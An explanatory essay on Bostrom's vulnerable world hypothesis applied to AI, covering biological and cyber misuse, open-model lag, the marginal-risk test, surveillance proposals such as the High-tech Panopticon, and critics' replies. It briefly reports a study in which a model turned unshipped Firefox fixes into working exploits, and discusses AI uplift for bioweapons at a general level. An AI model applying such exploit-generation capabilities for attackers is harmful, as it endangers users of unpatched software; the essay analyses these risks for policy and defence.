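However good an AI model's advice is, a person who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment and do physical work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues removed part of this obstacle by giving every volunteer an equipped laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can also check who their customers are and what they want, which nobody could do for everyone who buys glass, the material in the easy-nukes thought experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve this screening.

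However, an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders, so even if 38 out of 40 suppliers do, a person could still find and use one of the other two. Some biologists think the remaining work takes only basic laboratory skills, as Jia and colleagues argue.

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, because the weapon is a program and a model can write it. But cyberattacks have so far done much less damage than a nuclear bomb would. NotPetya, among the costliest attacks ever, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017 by the White House's estimate. World GDP is well over $100 trillion, so reaching Bostrom's economic threshold would mean losing at least $50 trillion a year for over a decade, or about 5,000 times NotPetya's damage each year.

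An attack that cut off a continent's electricity for months would do far more harm than this sum reflects, especially if Manheim is right that modern economies depend on a few fragile systems. Even so, a Type-1 vulnerability requires a single technology that is both easy to use and destructive enough. Hacking is becoming easy but doesn't do enough damage, while biological attacks, which could, aren't yet easy to carry out.

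### Time to prepare

Delay achieves little with easy nukes, but even a few months can be valuable if a defense is possible. AISI describes open models' lag behind closed ones as "preparation time", during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

This happened with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model, GLM-5.3, arrived less than five months after the announcement. This gave defenders a real head start, although they still had to fix the vulnerabilities they found.

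Defenders have roughly the lag, plus any early access they get before the closed model's launch, minus the time it takes someone to notice the danger. In that time they have to find the weakness, make a remedy and deliver it to everyone who needs it. Delivery can take the longest. Suppose half of the remaining unprotected computers receive a fix each month. After three months, 12.5 per cent are still unprotected, and after six and a half months about 1 per cent are. If the computers are instead old hospital machines and it takes six months to protect half of them, 71 per cent are still unprotected after three months and 47 per cent after six and a half.

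The preparation time also goes only to people who can use the closed models. A small security team that cannot get access to Mythos has to wait for a comparable open model, as the criminals do. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced cyber defense tools should be available to smaller teams and open-source software developers, not only to users of a few closed models.

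### Patches and vaccines

The best reason to expect defenders to keep up with attackers in cybersecurity is that software companies can send a security fix to millions of computers in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. Google has already used language models this way to test open-source software.

But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3 was able to use fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to work out how to attack people who still had the old version. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Defenders who relied on having weeks to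 deliver a fix may now have to deliver it almost as soon as they publish it.

Biological defense is much slower. In January 2020 scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19. About eleven months later, a regulator authorized the first vaccine that had passed large trials, which was extraordinarily fast. A year after that, more than two-fifths of the world's people had not received a dose. Factories had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to keep them cold and inject them one person at a time.

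Eleven months is longer than nearly every estimate of the lag. Even a lag of a year or two would not be enough, because vaccine makers would have to know which pathogen to prepare for, and an attacker might choose or design another. It would be better to use the time for protection that works against many pathogens, such as masks and cleaner indoor air, and for screening DNA orders. Factories need time to make the equipment, and builders need years to install better ventilation. If this work takes five years, people have to start long before there is evidence that any closed model could help an attacker.

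A six-month lag could therefore be long enough for a browser, too short for a hospital's computers and almost irrelevant to a vaccine. AI may help design vaccines faster, but somebody still has to manufacture and deliver them.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that giving defenders powerful AI often tips the balance in their favor. By September 2026 they had become less confident about cybersecurity. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say it is plausible that better AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defense, and that the evidence justifies urgent action even though nobody can be certain yet. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they had paid too little attention to how uneven its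 progress is.

Hacking was a bad case for their argument about slow adoption. They now say hacking has unusual properties that let AI agents carry it out by themselves, so an attacker doesn't need an organization to change its habits first. They still think most of their framework has held up, and want investment in defenses against particular dangers, including biological ones.

In November they started a research organization with Rishi Bommasani. Announcing it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks and "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning the models and limiting who has them. This is consistent with the 2025 essay, but it also means that control over access, one of the main differences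 between AI and easy nukes, offers little lasting protection. If they are right about access, most of their case depends on defenses that are not yet complete.

### The marginal-risk test

Skeptics about the dangers of open models often judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger its release adds to what people could already do with the internet, experts and older models. The marginal risk of easy nukes is enormous, because no private person could destroy a city before Szilard's discovery and almost anyone could once it spread.

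An AI model may make little difference, as seemed to be the case in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues suggests a much larger difference for tasks that involve no physical work. Both studies used closed models, so the marginal risk of publishing a particular model's weights could be smaller still if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

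The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made an argument of this kind about hacking in the fall of 2026. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open model in April. He expected more attacks, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month when he wrote this, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

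After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stands by it but says he is nervous about it. He no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for a period in which the software industry will have to make expensive changes to how it works. He also points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Someone using the Firefox flaws, for instance, would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

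A month or two is a short time to look for harm, since criminals need time to learn new tools and victims may not notice a break-in for months. The test can also mislead when people apply it to one model at a time. If each new open model makes an attack 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, an attack that very rarely succeeded at first will be about 38 times as likely to succeed after 20 releases. Every developer could still truthfully say that its own model added little. An analyst can avoid this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2022, as well as with the models already available.

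### Signs of movement towards or away from Type-1

The dispute is partly about facts that people can observe. These are some of the observations that would favor each side:

| What to watch | Towards a Type-1 vulnerability | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials | Novices with a current open model succeed far more often than novices with only the internet | The two groups still do about equally well |
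| Materials | Buyers can easily find suppliers who don't check orders, or need no special materials | Nearly all suppliers check, and test purchases fail |
| Lag of open models | It is shorter than the time needed to deliver protection | It is longer than that time |
| Damage | One person or small group causes deaths in the millions or shuts down a country for months | Victims of even the worst attacks recover within weeks |
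| Defense | Attackers routinely use flaws before fixes arrive | Most fixes arrive first, and cities have protection against unfamiliar pathogens |

A change in one row may not matter much unless the others change too. A novice who can do the laboratory work but can't buy the materials is not yet an empowered actor. A short lag is also less worrying if the newest closed models can't help anyone cause mass death.

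The number of newly disclosed software flaws is easy to track, but it is hard to interpret because it rises when either attackers or defenders find more flaws, as defenders did with Mythos. The share of flaws that criminals exploited before most users received a fix would be more informative.

For biology, researchers could learn a good deal by repeating the laboratory trial with a current open model and having volunteers obtain their own equipment and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. If most volunteers failed at the purchasing stage, governments would have good reason to strengthen checks on purchases. If many succeeded at every stage, the remaining protection would be that few people want to kill millions.

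## Surveillance, global governance and other proposed remedies

Bostrom doesn't think a civilization can depend for long on how few people want to kill millions. He lists the ways a society might stabilize itself and rules out most of them. People could restrict technological development, change one another's motives, police so well that practically no attack succeeds, or create a world authority strong enough to make states cooperate. They could also try narrower measures, such as secrecy and control of materials. For a Type-1 vulnerability, he is left with near-perfect policing in every country and an authority that can force reluctant countries to adopt it.

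### What Bostrom rules out

Because Bostrom counts ideas and institutions as technology, a complete halt to technological development would mean people everywhere stopped inventing almost anything. He thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more sympathetic to narrow bans. For example, he would discourage research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth the danger. But a narrow ban works only if people know what to ban, and in 1932 nobody had reason to suspect that glass and batteries could be dangerous.

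Secrecy fails in the easy-nukes story because too many people can leak the method or rediscover it. Bostrom adds that real institutions are badly prepared to keep dangerous discoveries secret. A 1951 American law lets defense agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but it doesn't cover inventors who never apply for a patent. American agencies also tried and failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. The debate among scientists over whether to publish some bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom admits that this record is biased, because the public would never hear about a secret that scientists kept successfully.

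Controlling materials works for uranium but not for things already in every home, and deterrence doesn't work on people who expect to die. Caution helps mainly with accidents, and only if no careless inventor follows the cautious one. Risk assessment is useful only if somebody acts on it. It can even do harm, since a report on how people might misuse a discovery may give readers the idea.

These rejections are convincing for easy nukes, but Bostrom asks whether each measure is a general solution by itself, and partial measures can work in combination. If four independent measures each stopped 80 per cent of attempts, only 0.16 per cent would get through all four, or about 13 out of 8,000. The pure easy-nukes case is so hard because most of the usual measures would stop almost nobody, so combining them would help very little. A real weapon might need a rare ingredient, some training and several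 months of work, each of which would give the police a chance to stop the attempt.

### How good the policing would have to be

The weapon determines how close to perfect the police must be. The table compares a bomb that destroys one city with a pathogen that kills billions. It assumes that one person can make either and that there are 8,000 attempts, the number implied by Bostrom's guess of one person in a million.

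| Share of attempts that police stop | Expected number of cities destroyed | Chance of at least one release of the pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | Practically certain |
| 99% | 80 | Practically certain |
| 99.9% | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because fewer people would release a plague than bomb a city. Still, a police force that could save a civilization from easy nukes might be hopeless against the pathogen. If police stopped 99 per cent of bombers, 80 cities would still be lost, which would be the worst disaster in history but probably not devastation by Bostrom's definition.

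One lax country could undo the work of all the others. Suppose police stop 99.99 per cent of attempts everywhere except in a country with 1 per cent of the world's population, where they stop half. About 40 attacks in or from that country would succeed, compared with fewer than one from the rest of the world. Would-be attackers might also move there.

Bostrom therefore says that if a biological weapon were deadly enough, even one state without the necessary controls would be unacceptable. He compares a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This is why a problem that starts with individuals leads him to global governance. He adds that, for the hypothesis, it would in theory be enough if one superpower could impose the controls on everyone else in an emergency.

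### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" takes its name from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or armed police.

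People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used. He also suggests a version in which 100 random citizens watch each anonymized suspicious feed, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

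Bostrom does not estimate what worldwide surveillance would cost. He says that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But $140 is a large part of what an average person in the poorest countries produces in a year, so richer countries would have to pay most of the bill.

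The cost would depend heavily on the number of false alarms, for which Bostrom gives no figures. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer needed five minutes to check each alarm, the world would need about 330,000 full-time officers. At one false alarm per person per day, it would need about 120 million, and paying them about $9,000 a year each would use the entire budget, including the money for cameras.

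Bostrom says that the success of surveillance depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether police can tell them apart from innocent activity. Police might be able to recognize someone making an easy nuke, since few people would have another reason to put glass, metal and a battery together in exactly that way. Time is the bigger problem, because a drone could arrive before the bomb is finished if assembly takes an afternoon, but not if it takes a minute.

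Someone also has to program the software to recognize the weapon. Nobody can do that while only the inventor knows about it, so his first bomb might go unnoticed unless he talked about his plans. Once the authorities learn about the weapon, they have to tell the people who run the system, which gives the secret many more chances to leak.

Governments without a Panopticon might try a cruder policy that Bostrom imagines, locking up anyone who appears to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent people. To keep to that ratio, a test that caught every plotter could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, 80 million innocent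 people would go to prison. Bostrom also mentions milder versions, in which suspects would have to wear tags or could not buy certain equipment.

### The case for building it early

Bostrom thinks it would be dangerous to wait for a real black ball to appear before building the Panopticon, because the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack, and a reliable system would take many years to build. Agreement between countries could take even longer. Both Cold War superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the danger by getting rid of most of their weapons. Instead, the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of effort led to only limited disarmament.

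He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this is "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that somebody would only have to switch on. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who warns that compulsory cameras in homes would be hard to remove and very dangerous in the wrong hands, even if officials used them only with a warrant for many years.

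Bostrom has three answers. A careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. Protection against Type-1 threats might also be worth some added risk of totalitarianism. And designers could build in safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system.

Stricter safeguards against abuse also let more attackers through. Suppose five parties must all agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse. If they decide independently, only one attempted abuse in 100,000 succeeds. But if each party approves 99 per cent of genuine alarms, all five approve only about 95 per cent of them, and about 5 per cent of attackers get through. If three votes out of five are enough, the system misses only about one attacker in 100,000, but roughly one attempted abuse in 120 succeeds.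 These figures assume that the parties decide independently, but a government that wanted to abuse the system would probably start by replacing the people who vote.

The choice also depends on how bad the two outcomes are. A civilization could recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it, but might never recover from a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance. A permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe. So a person who cares most about the very long term has a strong reason not to build the machine, unless the weapon also threatens extinction.

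Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to resolve the most dangerous conflicts between states. The article "offers no judgment about the overall balance", and Bostrom deliberately says little about the disadvantages because he thinks people already know them well.

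### What could go wrong with more governance

Robin Hanson objects in his Overcoming Bias reply that if Bostrom looks for unnoticed benefits of governance, somebody should also look for unnoticed dangers. In his own example, from his post *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that some kinds of systems improve and grow while others decay and die, and he worries that global governance may make the whole world system decay faster. When a country's institutions decay today, its people can copy a more successful neighbor or move there, but a world government would leave them no neighbor to copy or move to.

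Bostrom admits much of this. He says a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a bad enough ideology captured it, "it could be game over for political progress". If each of 200 independent countries has a 1 per cent chance of falling under a permanent tyranny in the next century, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will, but practically no chance that all will. If a single world government has the same 1 per cent chance, the expected share of people under tyranny is the same, but if it falls, everyone will live under the tyranny, with nowhere to flee and nobody outside to help them.

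Hanson also quotes the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law", and suspects that basing policy on extreme but unlikely scenarios similarly leads to bad policy. Some of these scenarios call for more government and others for less, and weighing them against each other is very hard. He would instead work on improving governance, so that it brings more benefits with fewer drawbacks. This is sensible advice, but it wouldn't help a government that learned tomorrow that anyone could make a nuclear bomb.

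In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) are more concerned with who would get the power. They examine Nathan Sears's proposal to make the survival of humanity a goal of security policy, much as the survival of the nation is now. They use securitization theory, from international relations, which holds that leaders who can present something as a threat to survival can justify exceptional measures that people would not otherwise accept. If the thing to protect is all of humanity, the measures can reach everyone on Earth. Hobson and Corry call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic indication so far of where an uncritical use of this reasoning may lead.

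They also think it matters that Bostrom is worried about a risk rather than a threat. A threat, such as an army at the border, has a definite source, and the emergency ends when the army leaves. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, so there is always a reason to keep the emergency measures. They fear that powerful countries would end up pursuing "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

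The hypothesis could be useful to powerful people and still be true. But nobody can test it in the ordinary way, so a government that wanted more power could appeal to it at any time, whatever the evidence. This makes it risky to build the system before anyone can identify a specific weapon.

Ćirković thinks that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom and that his measures are proportionate to the threat. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that the essay argues against Bostrom as if he advocated positions that he only analyzes. Both are right about what Bostrom wrote. But he describes one remedy much more vividly than any other and gives a cost that the world could afford, so it is not surprising that some readers think he recommends it.

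Hobson and Corry draw on Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), which describes a common view that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent existential catastrophe, "including through exceptional actions", because the future could be so valuable. The easy-nukes thought experiment doesn't depend on this view, because the deaths of more than a billion living people are reason enough to take it seriously.

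### A libertarian's version

The argument has troubled even Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado who defends anarcho-capitalism, the view that private firms could replace the state. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) calls the argument an important one against liberty and hard to answer. He doesn't mention Bostrom.

Unlike Bostrom, Huemer begins with future generations. If the human species lasts another million years with eight billion people living 80 years each, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost any of it for bad purposes. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and Huemer predicts that the species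 will be gone the next day.

"The next day" could be literally true even if each person were very unlikely to end the world. If all eight billion people had the power to do so, and each had a one in 3.5 billion chance of using it on a given day, extinction by the end of that day would be 90 per cent likely. The weak point is the claim that technology must eventually give everyone this power. That claim extrapolates from past inventions, and Hanson had yet to see data showing such a trend in the damage that small groups do.

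Huemer considers three solutions. He doubts that governments can restrict every dangerous technology, because they cannot foresee them all. Defensive technology has the same problem, and he thinks defense usually costs more than attack. He recalls that when the Soviet Union was considering missile defense, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would build more missiles, which was cheaper. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, including government officials. Huemer also lists a fourth option, "a better alternative", which he leaves blank for readers to fill in.

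They found this difficult. One pointed out that states have killed far more people than lone criminals have. Huemer agreed but said this did not explain what to do about the criminals. A commenter in the forum thread *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny* replied that monitoring is no better than the other options, because it creates a single point of failure and the people in charge answer to nobody. Huemer's objection to targeted restrictions also applies at least partly to monitoring, since police who can't foresee a weapon may not recognize somebody making it.

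According to the same thread, Huemer said in 2021 that Bostrom's hypothesis was the strongest argument for keeping the state. He still rejects the state, and in July 2026 he explained in his newsletter, Fake Noûs, how people could have law, order and national defense without a government.

### Shrinking the residual

An alternative to watching everyone is to try to produce fewer people who want mass destruction. Bostrom thinks this would achieve little against Type-1 vulnerabilities, because he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

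Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for the number of attackers needed as about equally likely. Suppose the possible numbers cover *k* orders of magnitude, with the size of the residual at the top. Halving the residual then saves civilization only if the weapon needs more than half of its members. Those numbers cover log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, orders of magnitude, so

reduction in risk ≈ 0.30/*k*

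The reduction is 10 per cent if *k* is three and 5 per cent if *k* is six. But every weapon requires at least one attacker, so *k* can be at most 3.9 for a residual of 8,000 people. For the reduction to be as small as 5 per cent, the residual would have to contain about a million people.

The formula assumes that everyone in the residual can get the weapon and will use it. If only specialists can get it, halving the number of dangerous people does much more good. If there are 180,000 specialists and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, there is a 16 per cent chance that at least one is. Halving each specialist's chance of being dangerous reduces this to about 9 per cent. Bostrom accepts that changing people's motives could help more in the first years, while few people can use the weapon.

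Ćirković thinks even a modest reduction is worth having because it gains time. In John Sotos's model of how long civilizations last, halving the number of dangerous people doubles the median lifetime, say from 39 years to 78. This would only postpone the disaster if the danger never ended, but if scientists developed a good defense in 20 years, the chance of disaster before then would fall from 30 per cent to 16 per cent. Halving the residual would then nearly halve the risk. Bostrom's 5 to 10 per cent is therefore about right for weapons that almost anybody can use and nobody can defend against, but too pessimistic when few people have the skill or a defense is coming.

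Nobody has shown how to achieve such a reduction, though. Huemer points out that some people kill themselves even though evolution shaped people to survive, and that some commit murder even though every culture teaches them not to. Ćirković proposes fighting totalitarianism, meaning both repressive governments and the ideologies behind them. He calls his idea the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young Chinese astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labor brigade. Years later, at a military radio station, she receives a warning from an alien civilization to stay silent. She has come to despise humanity, so she answers and invites the aliens to invade.

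Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalized a significant part of the real apocalyptic residual, either by teaching people to glorify death or by making its victims hate the world. His main objection to surveillance is therefore that if its growth slowly makes a society totalitarian, it will create more people who want to destroy civilization, which will seem to justify still more surveillance.

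His evidence is thin, since it consists mostly of a novel and general remarks by scholars of totalitarianism. Several of the best-known people who wanted mass destruction, including Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, Kaczynski and the Columbine killers, lived in democracies. But repressive governments hide attacks and arrest people early, so the public record may miss cases like Ye's.

Even if Ćirković is right, the effect would have to be very large to cancel out an effective surveillance system. Suppose the police stop 99 per cent of attempts but their methods triple the residual from 8,000 to 24,000. There would be 240 successful attacks, compared with 80 if the residual had not grown and 8,000 without surveillance. If the police stop only half of all attempts, doubling the residual cancels the entire benefit. His vicious circle is therefore most dangerous with partial surveillance, which most countries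 would have for years before they had anything like a Panopticon. The vicious circle would also leave many more enemies if the surveillance system ever broke down.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies to find black balls before anyone draws them. The map would resemble the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show players what they must invent before they can build something else. Researchers would look for the dangerous branches and decide what to do about them. His model comes from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, whose heroine can select any invention in a vast database and see all the others it requires.

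In practice, forecasters use much more modest methods: they survey experts, analyze patents and run simulations. Ćirković is interested in combining such methods when the evidence is vague and the criteria conflict, as researchers have done in the aerospace industry. He admits that nobody is close to a complete map, but says the burden is on skeptics to prove that one is impossible.

A map would be most useful when scientists can see a danger many years ahead, as with mirror life. But with easy nukes, somebody must discover that the glass-and-battery bomb works before they can mark it on the map, and marking it there reveals the secret. Nielsen compares such weapons to demons that people can summon by saying their true names. He thinks this has already happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading companies.

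### Getting the defense first

Differential technological development means slowing down technologies that look dangerous and speeding up ones that mostly protect. It avoids part of this problem because people don't need to identify every black ball. Bostrom, who stated the principle in 2002, says it can help even if people are bound to invent everything eventually, because the order in which they invent things still matters.

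Suppose a weapon will arrive ten years before the defense against it, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in each of those years. The total risk is about 40 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years and bringing the defense forward by three would cut the gap to four years and the risk to about 19 per cent. Bostrom uses the same idea about timing against scientists who say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. He says they are wasting their time if their work doesn't change when a discovery happens, and that if it does, even a month may matter.

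Somebody still has to pay for the defenses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, preferably without giving more power to a central authority. Nielsen sees considerable overlap with Bostrom's principle, and says Buterin puts more emphasis on getting markets to support it. But Nielsen thinks neither of them has solved the funding problem. If one company's air filters stop an epidemic, people who never bought one benefit too, so companies will make too few. Nielsen likes Buterin's efforts to design new ways of funding such public goods. He also suggests taxing companies for the harm their technologies do, possibly including a "danger tax" on AI.

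If it works, Buterin's approach would be much better for liberty than the Panopticon. The commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* mentions very good vaccines, protective equipment and stronger immune systems as ways to deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. None of these would stop a nuclear explosion. Bostrom acknowledges that differential development is no solution if attack keeps its advantage over defense even after technology has advanced as far as it can. Easy nukes would probably be such a case, since he suspects that no affordable protection against nuclear explosions is possible.

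The likely length of the danger also matters for surveillance. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) discusses the idea that humanity is living through an era of elevated extinction risk. If that era ends because defenses catch up, people could in principle switch off an emergency surveillance system. With easy nukes, they would need the system for as long as anyone could get the materials for a bomb, such as glass.

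### Surveillance that people could trust

Nielsen regards the Panopticon as an extreme measure and suspects there are other solutions. But he also asks whether anyone could design surveillance that leaves people at least as free as they are now while stopping catastrophic attacks. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provable" to mean backed by very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

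He finds some encouragement in present-day surveillance. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. Yet he thinks Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency have done surprisingly little harm to individuals, considering how much they know. He also says that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among groups with different motives, and have faced little competition, so designers could make many obvious improvements.

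Nielsen's comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because a person can leave a phone at home and Apple cannot send armed police. The Panopticon would have to be compulsory and backed by force. Outside oversight would help, but his idea is still a research question rather than a design. Any design would also have to resolve the trade-off between preventing abuse and catching nearly every attacker.

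### Targeted measures in biology

Bostrom's practical suggestions are much more modest than the Panopticon. He says that people who want to protect civilization might sensibly begin with partial solutions in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, and most of his examples are in biology. Governments could require background checks in certain laboratories, license amateur biologists, and make suppliers find out who their customers are. Instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, they could have a small number of companies make DNA to order, because inspectors can monitor a few companies much more easily than thousands of machines in garages.

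Some of the proposed controls already exist. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the staff who work with them, and federal agencies vet those staff too. Bostrom sees two gaps in such rules. They differ between countries, so someone with bad intentions can look for a lenient one, and most cover samples of microbes rather than the information and technology for making them. He also wants research funders to consider whether a result would make bioterrorism easier, and supports disease monitoring and better air filters.

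He warns that such measures would cover only some scenarios and might not last. They would do nothing about a bomb made from household materials. This table compares the proposals in the pure easy-nukes case and in milder ones.

| Proposal | Pure easy nukes | Milder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A delay at best | Useful if the method is complicated |
| Control of materials | Useless, because everybody has them | Very effective if one ingredient is rare |
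| Shrinking the residual | Too weak unless the reduction is enormous | Useful if few people have the skill, or a defense is coming |
| Mapping technologies | Could give a warning, but also reveal the method | Useful if scientists can recognize the danger early |
| Differential development and defensive acceleration | Works only if a defense is possible | Often the best option, especially against disease |
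| Targeted measures in biology | Irrelevant | Useful while attackers need laboratories or suppliers |
| High-tech Panopticon | Might work if every country has it and police can arrive in time | Could work, but at a far higher price than the alternatives |
| Provably beneficial surveillance | Might work if anyone can design it | Same, with less danger of tyranny |

Only the two kinds of surveillance have much chance of working in the pure case, and neither is certain to. But in the milder cases, an attacker has to order DNA, learn a technique and work for months, and he can fail at any of these stages even if nobody watches him at home.
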